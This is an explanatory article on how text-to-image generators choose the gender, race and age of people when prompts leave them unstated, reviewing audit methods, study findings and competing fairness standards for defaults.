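# Whom AI-generated images should show when the request does not say

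## What does an image generator have to decide when the request does not say who is in the picture?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description into a picture. People use them to illustrate news stories, textbooks, advertisements and much else. Many of the pictures contain people, and many of the requests say very little about them.

The request "a nurse helping a CEO" names two jobs and an action, but not either person's gender, age, race, skin tone or build. It also leaves open whether the nurse is giving medical care or helping to pick up dropped papers, whether the scene is a ward or a boardroom, and where the camera is. Most of these gaps are harmless, but those in gender, race and age (the demographic attributes) matter more, because the picture will add to the many others from which viewers learn what nurses and CEOs look like. Researchers call a request like this an underspecified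 prompt because it leaves open something that the image must show.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that English grammar does not require writers to state anyone's gender, so "a boss addressing workers" is a complete description. But a realistic picture of the boss needs a face. They consider two ways around this. A system can keep the image vague by showing a stick figure, a blurred background figure or a person facing away from the viewer. Or it can return a set of pictures that covers the range of people the words allow. They expect the second approach to be more workable when a system can return several images, though they leave open what range the set should cover. Neither approach helps much when the user wants one photograph-like picture with a visible face, because the system must still choose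 whom to show.

*Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, a 2025 paper, calls this filling-in "attribute hallucination" and gives the example of "a doctor" who is repeatedly drawn as a man in a white coat. The label is a little unfair, because the paper's definition covers any attribute that the prompt does not imply, so every realistic picture of a doctor contains a hallucination, whoever it shows. A generator has to draw something when the user has not specified an attribute and has not been asked about it, so it will always have a default, though some defaults are better than others.

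### From the words to the face

In many systems, a language model expands the user's request into a longer description before it reaches the image model, often out of the user's sight. This step is called prompt rewriting. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, observed it in DALL-E 3, then OpenAI's image generator, where "generate a banana" became a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. If a user asks for a nurse, the rewriter can specify the nurse's gender just by using the word "she". Developers also use this step to add diversity deliberately.

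Leaving attributes out of the rewritten prompt does not keep them open, however. Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person" twenty times. A typical rewrite described a tailored suit, a luxury watch and an office with a view of the skyline, and none of the twenty mentioned gender, ethnicity or age. All twenty pictures showed someone who looked white, male and young. The researchers concluded that the image model had supplied those traits. That seems mostly right, although the suit and the office may also have influenced them.

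Next, a text encoder converts the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that guides the drawing. Some newer generators use a large language model for this, and it reads the request together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on how to interpret and enrich what users type. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write the process as two functions:

e = f(u; s) and x = g(e, ε)

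Here u is the user's prompt, s the system prompt, e the embedding, ε random noise and x the finished image. Demographic attributes can enter through s, before g generates the image. When Park and colleagues turned the embeddings of neutral job titles back into text, the text often contained gendered words that were not in the prompt. The attributes in that text agreed with those in the generated images 64% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because two sources that both lean male will often agree by chance. The gendered words became much rarer when the researchers removed the system prompt, which is better evidence that attributes enter through s.

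The model then draws the picture. The studies discussed here examined diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps until a picture remains. Commercial systems with other designs may behave differently. The same request with different starting noise can produce a different person. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) reason that for "a photo of a person" the choice of gender must come from that noise, because the text doesn't specify it. A diffusion model has cross-attention layers, which bring in the text, and self-attention layers, which let parts of the picture adjust to one another. They hypothesize that self-attention combines stray cues, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into one consistent person.

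To test this, the researchers shifted the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, towards "man" or "woman" at random. They scored the results by their distance from a target mix, where zero is a perfect match. The unmodified model scored 0.564 on gender. Shifting the activity after the cross-attention layers lowered the score to 0.365, and doing so after self-attention lowered it to 0.085. If the target is half men and half women, those scores correspond to splits of roughly 90–10, 76–24 and 56–44. The intervention therefore worked far better after self-attention, which is where the choice is made according to the hypothesis.

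The random noise selects the individual picture, but training determines how many of the possible noise patterns lead to a picture of a man, so the odds of getting one aren't necessarily even.

Once the images are drawn, software may check or rank them. A safety filter can block a picture. A reward model, which scores images for qualities such as beauty or fit with the prompt, can pick the best of several candidates or steer the drawing towards a higher score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined the steering. The researchers used prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". They found starting noise that produced, say, an Asian woman, then adjusted the noise to raise the score. People who had looked non-White in the original pictures looked White after the adjustment in 89.2% of cases with the reward model HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward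 and 36.2% with CLIP. Choosing the best of four finished pictures is a weaker intervention than adjusting the noise, so these percentages probably overstate the effect of ordinary selection. The direction should be the same, since selection uses the same scores.

### How early the person is settled

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, tested when features of an image become fixed by changing the prompt partway through generation. For example, the prompt could change from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person". If the switch comes too late, the new word has no effect. Across five models, style, season and weather became fixed first, age and gender typically around the middle, and accessories later still. Unusual pairings, such as a male cashier, had to be introduced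 earlier than common ones.

In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) place the key moment earlier. In the four generators they tested, most of the difference in layout between pictures of men and pictures of women appeared within the first 10 to 20% of steps, and gender became recognisable at about the same time. When they used one gender's prompt for the early steps and then switched to the other's, three of the four generators showed the requested gender in only 50 to 81% of images. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a trait can be recognisable early and still be changed by rewording the prompt for some time afterwards.

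Both studies changed the words and looked at the results. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu instead tried to read the unfinished picture directly. A model's activations are the numbers inside it at a given moment. The researchers trained a language model to take in the activations of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after step 6, 13 or 21 of 28, and to answer ordinary questions about the finished image. They separated questions about what the prompt had stated from questions about what it had left open. The prompt "a doctor" leaves the person's age, hair colour and clothing open, while "a woman in red" states her gender and the colour of her clothes.

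Unstated details of the final picture are present in the model before a viewer could make them out. At step 6, about a fifth of the way through generation, the reader used the model's activations to answer 66.6% of the questions about these details correctly. A somewhat larger vision model, given the blurry image decoded at the same step, answered 43.5% correctly. The reader got 35.9% right without any activations, by guessing from the wording of the questions, so the activations added about 30 percentage points.

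Some details are easier to read at that stage than others. Answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while answers about clothing, hair and colour improved much more. Yamamoto and colleagues give no separate figure for gender or race, so we can't tell from their work at which step the nurse becomes a woman. They also tested only one generator and relied on AI judges, although two different judges agreed on more than 90% of the reader's answers. A wrong answer at step 6 could mean that the detail does not exist yet or that the reader missed it.

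There is some evidence that the model processes stated and unstated attributes differently. Zaleska and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's activations when it drew a man for "a photo of a person" from those when it drew a man for "a photo of a man". The classifier was right 62% of the time for men and 71% in the equivalent test for women, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

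### One picture and a million

There is nothing wrong with a single image of a female nurse and a male CEO. Such people exist, the request allows them, and the user may be perfectly happy. But if a million images all show this pair, their viewers never see a male nurse or a female CEO in them, and nobody could find that pattern by inspecting one image.

The way a generator turns probabilities into people greatly affects whom its images show. Suppose 10% of the workers in a job are women, and 10% of the users who ask for a picture of such a worker have a woman in mind. A generator that always draws the most likely person would never show a woman, while one that draws men and women at random in proportion to their shares, which is called sampling, would show a woman in about 10% of its pictures.

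| Out of 1,000 pictures | Always the likeliest person | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of women | 0 | about 100 |
| Pictures that match the gender the user had in mind | 900 | about 820 |

Always drawing the likeliest person reduces a 10% share to 0%, while sampling keeps it at 10%, apart from chance variation. But as the second row shows, always drawing a man matches the user's intention 90% of the time, while sampling matches it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A developer who counts satisfied users one at a time would therefore choose the man every time, even though this leaves out a tenth of the profession.

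Selecting among candidate images can have a similar effect, even when the generator samples evenly. If a system generates four candidates, each equally likely to show a man or a woman, and its scorer always ranks images of men higher, the selected image shows a woman only when all four candidates do, which happens about 6% of the time.

Real generators fall between the two columns. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), for instance, more than 80% of the neutral faces from six of the eight models looked 20 to 39 years old. The sampling procedure has some influence on such bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that bias appears early in generation and that extra noise at that stage can reduce it, although one of its demonstrations involves background colour, not people.

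A user needs a fair number of pictures to tell which way a system is behaving. If a generator draws women 10% of the time, a user who receives four pictures has a 66% chance of seeing no women, and a user who receives twenty has a 12% chance. The twenty male-looking "successful people" from DALL-E 3 would be a one-in-a-million result if the generator drew women half the time, but unremarkable if it drew them a tenth of the time.

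In all such counts, researchers can record only how a generated figure looks to a person or a classifier, because the figure has no ancestry or gender identity. Abdel Magid and colleagues say this and acknowledge that their categories simplify complex identities. Their classifier compares each generated face with photographs of real people who reported their own race and gender, then assigns the label of the closest group.

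The numbers therefore describe only what viewers are likely to see, and they include the classifier's mistakes. A classifier with two gender categories cannot assign a third. The categories also vary between studies. Abdel Magid and colleagues sort faces into Asian, Black, Latino and White, while Zaleska and colleagues use white, black, Asian and Indian. Because the second set has no Latino category, the two studies' percentages for race are not directly comparable.

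### Said, implied or left open

When a prompt names some of a person's attributes, the generator still has to fill in the others. A user who types "a male nurse helping a female CEO" has specified each person's gender and job, and a generator that draws anything else has failed, but the rest of their appearance is left open. Park and colleagues therefore exclude any attribute named in the prompt from their bias score and measure the rest. They found that "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Chakraborty and colleagues compared men and women in the same jobs, with the gender stated each time, and found that the generators more often drew the men working and the women posing. The women also looked younger in 79 of 80 combinations of job and generator, by 1.8 to 9.1 years on average depending on the generator.

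In other requests, the context implies who should appear. Baum and Villasenor give the examples of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should reflect the people who typically live in each city. Each scene implies a mix of people, and a realistic Tokyo street can include a few foreigners. A request for German soldiers of the Second World War leaves less room for variation, and Google's Gemini drew public criticism in early 2024 for showing them as racially diverse.

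"A nurse helping a CEO" neither states nor implies who the two people should be. Most nurses are women, which makes a female nurse likely but not implied, since a male nurse would satisfy the request completely. A racially diverse German unit, by contrast, contradicts the history that the user asked to see. The distinction is less clear if the user adds "in 1955" to the nurse request, which strongly suggests a male CEO without quite ruling out a woman.

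## Whom do image generators show when nobody tells them?

Researchers audit a generator's defaults by sending it many requests that don't say what the person should look like, counting who appears in the pictures, and comparing the counts with a benchmark such as the real workforce. In most audits, the people look mostly white, and men make up a larger share of the pictures than of the jobs. Exceptions include a Google model that drew women 94% of the time. Changing one word of the prompt can also reverse a result.

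### How an audit works

The researchers start with underspecified prompts, which they often call "neutral", such as "a photo of a nurse". They usually try several wordings and generate a batch of images for each.

Someone then has to label the apparent gender and race of each figure. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, paid three crowdworkers to label each picture and kept a label if at least two agreed. They also ran an automatic classifier, which is far cheaper, on the same occupations. Across occupations, the two methods' figures had a correlation of at least 0.99 for gender and 0.87 to 0.89 for the share of white people. The generators drew too few people outside the white and Black categories to compare the methods on other groups. A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant error, since a classifier that overcounted men by ten percentage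 points in every occupation would still have a correlation of 1. But the results suggest that automatic counts of gender are more trustworthy than automatic counts of race.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated 2,040 portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted them into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then generated pictures of workers and checked which clusters those pictures most resembled, so that nobody had to label individual figures. If most pictures of plumbers fall into clusters that came from prompts for white men, the generator has a default. The drawback is that the share of pictures in each cluster is harder to interpret than the share that show women.

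Small batches can mislead. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of pictures that show, say, a woman, and n is the number of pictures. With 10 pictures and an even split, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 10), or 31 percentage points. A researcher who counts five women in ten pictures therefore knows only that the generator draws women somewhere between 19% and 81% of the time. With 100 pictures the margin shrinks to about 10 points. To halve the margin, the researcher needs four times as many pictures.

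The formula fails when every picture shows a man, because p(1 − p) is then zero. An exact calculation gives the last column below.

| Pictures | Margin if half show women | Lowest plausible share of men if all show men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 69% |
| 20 | 22 points | 83% |
| 50 | 14 points | 93% |
| 100 | 10 points | 96% |
| 400 | 5 points | 99% |

Ten pictures are enough to reveal a very lopsided default but nearly useless for telling a 40% share from a 60% share. The margin of error covers only variation from the random starting noise. A classifier's mistakes and an unlucky choice of prompt wording add further error.

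### The first audits

The best-known early audits examined DALL-E 2 and the first versions of Stable Diffusion, which are now several generations old. For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 Stable Diffusion faces for each of ten occupations. All the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants looked female. Almost all the software developers (99%) looked white, compared with 56% who are white in the US workforce. Most of the cooks looked non-white and most of the chefs looked white, although cooks are in reality more likely than chefs to be white. The researchers labelled the faces with CLIP, a model that matches images to text and is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so a stereotype in CLIP could have affected both the pictures and the labels.

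Luccioni and colleagues tested three image generators on 146 occupations. In the middle fifth of jobs, where women are 47% of US workers, the clusters linked to the word "woman" contained 32% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 6% from DALL-E 2. In the fifth of jobs with the highest share of women (87% of workers), the figures were 83%, 78% and 56%.

Naik and Nushi generated 50 pictures per occupation and found that DALL-E 2 came within five percentage points of the real share of women in only eight of 43 occupations, and Stable Diffusion in seven. The small samples explain some of the misses, since even a generator that matched the workforce perfectly would land within five points only about half the time for an evenly split job. But such a generator would still have come that close in well over eight occupations. The misses went in both directions,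 and Stable Diffusion showed a larger share of women among pilots and police officers than there is in the workforce.

### Newer versions of an open model

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether such defaults fade as models improve. They compared four generations of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1, XL and 3 Medium) on 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female. With each model, they generated 20 images for each of five prompts per occupation, or 100 images per occupation and 8,000 in all. Women's shares of these occupations in the US workforce average almost exactly 50%, so a generator that matched them would draw about as many women as men.

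Men made up 77.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% from 2.1, 81.0% from XL and 70.1% from 3 Medium. Each figure is based on 2,000 images and has a margin of error of about two points, so the increase from 2.1 to XL and the decrease from XL to 3 Medium are real. The improvement varied by occupation. Version 3 Medium produced many more images of women as teachers and social workers than XL did, but 98% of its pilots were men. The share of people who looked white rose slightly over the four generations, from 57% to 62%.

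Gupta and Brown's most surprising result is that men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures of historically female jobs. In version 1.5, for instance, 35% of the nurses were classified as men. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier audits. Bianchi and colleagues found no male nurses in an early Stable Diffusion, and Luccioni and colleagues found that version 1.4 came close to the workforce's gender balance in the most female jobs. The wording may explain part of the difference, since several of Gupta and Brown's prompts described people at work rather than faces. Their classifier may also explain some of it. They let it assign a gender without first finding a face, and the 50 pictures that one of them checked by hand would have included only two or three nurses. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the same classifier labelled all of them. The results for jobs such as programmer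 are also more reliable, since at least 97% of the programmers were men in every version.

They also report that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. The percentage of men varied across the five prompts by a standard deviation of 9.6 points in version 1.5 and 13.3 in 3 Medium. But some of that sensitivity is noise, because with only 20 images per prompt, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job whose images are split evenly between men and women, and less for a lopsided one.

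### Commercial models

Results for Stable Diffusion may not hold for the systems most people use, because their developers may rewrite prompts or adjust the output. Gupta and Brown tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs, with 20 pictures for each. On average, 70% of the people it drew were men, compared with 84% for the four open models on the same jobs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the margin of error was around 20 points for most of the individual jobs.

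Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested two commercial systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, with four prompts that mentioned no job, and generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model. Gemini's pictures showed women 94% of the time, while GPT's showed men 71% of the time. A classifier labelled the people white in about 96% of each model's pictures, and both models mostly produced young adults.

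The prompt's wording hardly affected the gender of the people Gemini showed, but it had a large effect on GPT. GPT showed men in 99% of pictures for "a human being", 92% for "an individual" and 64% for "a person", but women in 73% for "someone". Nobody would choose between these words to change the person's gender. With 400 pictures per prompt, the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected for an earlier male bias, but an audit of finished pictures can't test that.

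The racial labels hide some variation. When Balestri measured skin colour directly, 71% of Gemini's pictures of "a person" were in the two middle steps of a six-step scale, compared with 6% of GPT's. Make-up and lighting could explain part of the difference, but the two models' "white" people evidently did not look alike.

Midjourney also tends to show men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes 134 Midjourney pictures, two for each of 67 occupations. Men appeared in 82% of the pictures whose prompt named the job and in 66% of those whose prompt described the work instead. Each job has only one picture per wording, so these figures describe Midjourney's average across many jobs and cannot support a claim about any particular job.

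Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, tested how OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 generate pictures a lecturer might put on slides, such as a software engineer debugging a project. They took 25 prompts from the materials of four university courses and generated ten pictures per prompt with each model. Two people labelled everyone who appeared.

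When GPT Image 2 drew one person alone, that person was a man in 125 of 134 pictures (93%), but women made up 46% of the people in its groups. Imagen 4 drew a man in 87 of its 114 pictures of one person (76%). Entezami and colleagues conclude that both models are more balanced when they draw groups, but the change was slight for Imagen. Women were 16% of its lone figures and 20% of the people in its groups. Men made up a smaller share of its groups than of its lone figures, mainly because the groups had a larger share of people whose gender the labellers could not tell.

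Skin tone followed a similar pattern. About 84% of GPT's lone figures and 95% of Imagen's had light skin. Most of GPT's groups mixed skin tones, while more than half of the people in Imagen's groups appeared only with people of similar skin tone. Asking GPT Image 2 for "a software engineer" would therefore give a user a different impression of who works in software than asking for "a software team."

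Each prompt produced only ten pictures, but some results were so lopsided that the small sample hardly matters. All ten people shown alone in GPT's pictures about using AI were men, and all ten in Imagen's were women. All 64 people whom GPT drew programming alone were men. GPT-image-1, an older OpenAI model, had drawn four women among the 20 programmers in Gupta and Brown's study, so these results show no sign that the newer model is more balanced, although the prompts differed.

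### The same request in German

Nearly all of this work uses English prompts. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared English with German prompts for 151 occupations and five generators, most of them older than the commercial models above. It used four pictures per prompt, which is far too few to judge one occupation, but the total of 21,140 is ample for comparing languages. A classifier sorted the faces into four ethnic groups, and the table gives the share labelled white.

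| Generator | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

Four of the five generators drew more white people when prompted in German, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew almost only white people. A German speaker may want a picture set in Germany, which could justify some increase, but the prompts did not mention a place. DALL-E 3's results barely changed, possibly because it rewrites German prompts into English.

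Gender is harder to compare between German and English because German job titles usually have a gender. *Buchhalter* can mean a male accountant or an accountant of either sex, while *Buchhalterin* always means a woman. When the prompt used the masculine form, more than 80% of the people Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew were men. That may be partly a stereotype and partly a reasonable reading of an ambiguous word. Across all five models, women appeared on average in 30% of the pictures of construction and maintenance jobs when the prompt was in German and 14% when it was in English. But the German prompts included a set in the feminine form, and if the averages include it, they overstate how often women appear by default.

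### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

A generator could under-represent women because its training pictures do, or because it exaggerates what is in them. The second possibility is puzzling, since training rewards a model for reproducing its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated it with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training pictures and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations they calculated

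A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures for the same job. If 25% of the engineers in the training data are women and the model draws 10%, then A is 40 − 25, or 15 points of amplification. They left out jobs that leaned towards men in one set of pictures and towards women in the other.

At first the model seemed to exaggerate, by 12.6 points on average in version 1.4. But some training captions mentioned gender, while the test prompts did not. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that indicated gender, against 30% of those showing men. Suppose that 10 of every 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. About 3 of those women and 63 of the 90 men would then have captions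 without gender words, so women would make up just under 5% of the pictures with such captions. Those are the pictures to compare with the results of a test prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic", which has no gender words either.

Captions differ from prompts in other ways too. A caption with the word "president" may refer to the head of a company or a basketball club, while the model generates a head of state when the prompt doesn't specify the kind of president. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with training pictures whose captions were closer to the prompts.

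| Training pictures in the comparison | Average amplification, version 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.6 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.7 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.4 points |

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, and the gap fell to 0.7 points. That figure understates the exaggeration, because many captions state the person's gender and the model follows them. For captions without gender words, the gap was 2.1 points, which is still small. Most of the apparent exaggeration therefore came from a mismatched comparison. Some remained with certain wordings, however. For example, with "a portrait photo of" a worker, the model exaggerated by 8.7 points even after both adjustments to the captions.

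The generated pictures can still misrepresent the workforce, because a model that faithfully copies training pictures with too few female engineers will also show too few. The finding is mainly useful for correcting this, since it suggests that developers should look at the training pictures whose captions don't mention gender, as well as the overall mix.

### What the pictures are compared with

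An audit compares images with a benchmark, and changing the benchmark can change the conclusion about the same images. In Gupta and Brown's data, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium was no better than version 1.5 when compared with an even split, since both were off by an average of 29 points. But it was clearly better when compared with the US workforce, because the average shortfall of women fell from 27 points to 20.

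For example, women made up between 12% and 20% of the pilots drawn by the three earlier versions, but only 2% of those drawn by 3 Medium. The real US share is 9%. The new version is clearly further from an even split, but compared with the workforce, the change is from somewhat too many women to somewhat too few.

Using labour statistics also requires choosing which jobs to group together and which country's figures to use. The 48% share of women that Gupta and Brown used for "scientist" covers both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are. Their figure of 46% for "cleaner" averages janitors (29%) with maids and housekeepers (89%), though hardly any real cleaning job has that mix. Klassert and colleagues used German employment figures and did not find the exaggeration that comparisons with US figures had shown, although their job categories matched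 the official ones only loosely.

The software pictures raise the same difficulty. Men make up 76% of Imagen 4's lone figures, close to their 74% share of bachelor's students in computer science in the United States. GPT Image 2's groups are nearly even, which is far from that share. Entezami and colleagues count the lone figures as biased and the groups as balanced because they treat an even mix as the goal. That goal is defensible, but it does not follow from the pictures. Naik and Nushi, who used workforce figures, warn that a generator could match them exactly and still be unfair, since the real shares are partly the result of bias. A larger sample of pictures would not settle which mix is fair, because that depends on values.

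## Which mix of people would be a fair default?

Suppose a user asks only for ten pictures of a CEO. Women head about 10% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) use this example to illustrate three standards of fairness, under which the pictures could show one woman, five women or ten women. They observe that researchers who study image generators rarely explain their choice of standard.

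If a tenth of the people in a role are women, showing one woman in ten pictures of that role would satisfy the proportional standard, under which the pictures match the shares in a reference population, the real group used as the benchmark. Showing five would satisfy the equal-shares standard, under which each group appears equally often whatever its real share. Showing ten would satisfy the corrective standard, under which an under-represented group appears more often than its real share, and even more often than the majority, to offset past exclusion. Two other candidates are typical depiction, which always shows the kind of person most associated with the role, here a man, and random choice, which draws lots for each picture.

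### One set of pictures, several verdicts

Let p* be the target share of women and p the share that a system actually produces. The system's error is the distance between them:

error = |p − p*|

Two imaginary systems each draw ten CEOs and ten nurses. One matches the workforce, and the other always shows equal numbers of women and men. For simplicity, women make up 90% of nurses in this example, which is close to the US figure. The table gives each system's errors in percentage points.

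| Standard | Target for CEOs (women) | Matching system (1 woman) | Even system (5 women) | Target for nurses (women) | Matching system (9 women) | Even system (5 women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical depiction | 0% | 10 | 50 | 100% | 10 | 50 |
| Proportional | 10% | 0 | 40 | 90% | 0 | 40 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 | 0 | 50% | 40 | 0 |
| Corrective | 100% | 90 | 50 | 0% | 90 | 50 |

The matching system meets the proportional standard exactly but misses the equal-shares standard by 40 points, and the reverse is true of the even system. A compromise doesn't help much. A system that draws three women among ten CEOs is 20 points from both targets, so one critic can call it biased against women and another can call it unrealistically diverse.

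The ranking of real models also reverses when the benchmark changes. For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 pictures of nurses with Stable Diffusion XL, and their classifier labelled 99.3% of them as women. They then built a modified version designed to produce equal shares, and it drew women 52.2% of the time. Compared with a workforce that is 90% women, the original model is off by 9 percentage points and the modified one by 38, but compared with an even split, the original is off by 49 points and the modified one by 2.

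An audit should report the direction of the error as well as its size. A system that draws no female CEOs and one that makes two in ten CEOs women both miss the proportional target by 10 points, but the first leaves women out while the second doubles their share.

There is also more agreement than the table suggests. People who favour the proportional standard and people who favour equal shares disagree about whether a generator that draws between 10% and 50% female CEOs should draw more, but they agree that one that draws none should. Some generators do draw no women for some jobs. Using a classifier, AlDahoul and colleagues found no women among Stable Diffusion XL's firefighters, again out of 10,000 pictures.

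### The arguments for each standard

**Typical depiction** is the best guess when a user wants one picture, because it matches what most users have in mind, but it leaves out everyone in the profession who isn't typical. Users can correct any default by asking for something else, so being able to ask for a female CEO is no reason to prefer a male default. Asking also doesn't help people who see pictures that somebody else requested. A picture doesn't need to show the usual gender to be recognisable, since a desk and a boardroom can identify a CEO and scrubs can identify a nurse.

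One argument for the **proportional standard** is that its results are truthful. Richter and colleagues borrow a distinction from earlier work on AI between truthfulness, which means that the output matches facts about the world, and fairness, which may require something else. A set of CEO pictures with one woman in ten is truthful in that sense, and anyone with the right statistics can check it. Richter and colleagues also found that users favour the proportional standard.

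The problem with matching the real shares, as Naik and Nushi pointed out, is that they are partly the result of bias. Defenders can answer that showing a disparity does not endorse it, and that hiding it could make people think it has gone away. They can add that most of the generators in the audits drew too few women even by this standard, so adopting it would often mean drawing more of them. That seems right, but it doesn't help in a job where few women work.

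Under the **equal-shares standard**, neither men nor women have a better claim to appear when a user types "a CEO", because the request does not mention gender. The standard needs no labour statistics, and AlDahoul and colleagues call it perhaps the most intuitive target.

An equal split is less neutral than it looks, however, because someone has to choose the groups. With two genders, the target is 50% each. For race, AlDahoul and colleagues used six groups, so each had a target of 16.7%. They got six by merging the East Asian and Southeast Asian categories in the photograph collection they used to train their classifier. If they had kept the collection's seven categories, each would have had a target of 14.3%, and the two Asian groups together would have had 28.6% instead of 16.7%.

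Equal shares can also misinform. Showing women as half of all CEOs would overstate their share in the Fortune 500 fivefold. One could object that a generic picture of a CEO is meant as an illustration rather than a statistic, since nobody who sees a stock photograph of a female pilot concludes that half of all pilots are women. This objection is convincing for one picture but less so for thousands, and it depends on how viewers respond, which researchers have tested.

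For the **corrective standard**, Richter and colleagues point to two philosophical defences of affirmative action. Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that it compensates people for exclusion from workplaces, and Thomas Nagel argues that it serves the common good. The compensation argument applies poorly to pictures, because a woman who was passed over for promotion gains very little when a generator draws a female CEO. The common-good argument applies better, because if pictures influence which jobs people think are open to them, showing more women in a job that has few could widen the next generation's choices.

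The corrective standard doesn't set how many more people from an under-represented group to show, or when to stop. The target of ten women in ten comes from Richter and colleagues' example, but 60% would also count as corrective. Men are under-represented in nursing, so applying the standard mechanically would remove women from pictures of a job that mostly women do. A supporter could limit the standard to groups that others kept out, or to particular uses for a particular time. One of the papers that Richter and colleagues review suggests temporary over-representation in advertisements. That is reasonable for a campaign, but harder to defend as the default for every user who asks for a CEO, since most of those users are not making a campaign.

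**Random choice** has precedents outside image generation, such as the lotteries for donor organs and university places that Richter and colleagues mention. A lottery is attractive when several people have equal claims and only one can be served. A picture of one person is a bit like this, because a system aiming for 10% women can only give women a 10% chance of appearing in it.

The obvious weakness of random choice is that someone has to set the odds. Even odds give the equal-shares target and odds of one in ten give the proportional target, so random choice is a way of carrying out another standard. It is also unreliable in small batches. If each picture of a CEO has a one in ten chance of showing a woman, a set of ten will contain no women 35% of the time. With even odds, about 11% of sets of ten will contain eight or more people of the same gender. When a user asks for ten pictures at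 once, the system can avoid this by filling quotas, so it needs random choice only for single pictures.

### More than one trait at a time

A system can meet its targets for gender, race and age separately and still miss badly on combinations of these traits. Suppose the target is an even split between women and men and between Black and white people, and ten pictures of CEOs show five white women and five Black men. The pictures meet both targets exactly, but they include no Black women or white men, although each of the four combinations should make up 25% of the pictures.

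Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, propose a measure that catches this. In simplified form it is

MPR = max over groups c of |G(c) − R(c)|

where G(c) is the share of generated pictures that show someone in group c, and R(c) is that group's share in the reference distribution. The groups can include combinations such as "Black woman", so the CEO pictures above would score 25 points instead of zero. The number of combinations grows quickly, however. Ten yes-or-no traits already produce 1,024 of them, far too many to check with a realistic number of pictures, and Jung and colleagues therefore allow an auditor to check combinations of only a few traits at a time.

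Their measure works with any target R, such as an even split or the workforce, and they call the choice of R a main challenge. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, also let the user declare a target, then add up the squared gaps between each group's target share and its observed share. The matching system's ten CEOs would score (0.1 − 0.5)² + (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.32 against an even split and zero against the Fortune 500. Nizam and Davis say explicitly that they aren't trying to determine the correct target. This is an honest way to run an audit because readers can see which target was used, but a developer still has to choose a target for users who don't declare one.

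Some audits score images against one standard and judge the result by another, without saying so. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* scored pictures from DALL-E on a five-point scale of sex diversity, where five meant an even split. The average was 3.2. The paper describes this as aligning well with the US physician workforce, which is 37% female and would score about 3.7. If a score of 3.2 corresponds to 32% women, the pictures are 5 percentage points short of the workforce and 18 short of an even split, so how well they do depends on the standard used.

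### Which CEOs, and nurses where?

The result of the proportional standard depends on which group is counted. The 10% figure covers 500 very large companies, while most CEOs run something smaller. If women headed, say, 30% of all companies, a set of pictures with one woman in ten would match the share at the 500 large companies but fall 20 percentage points short of the share at all companies.

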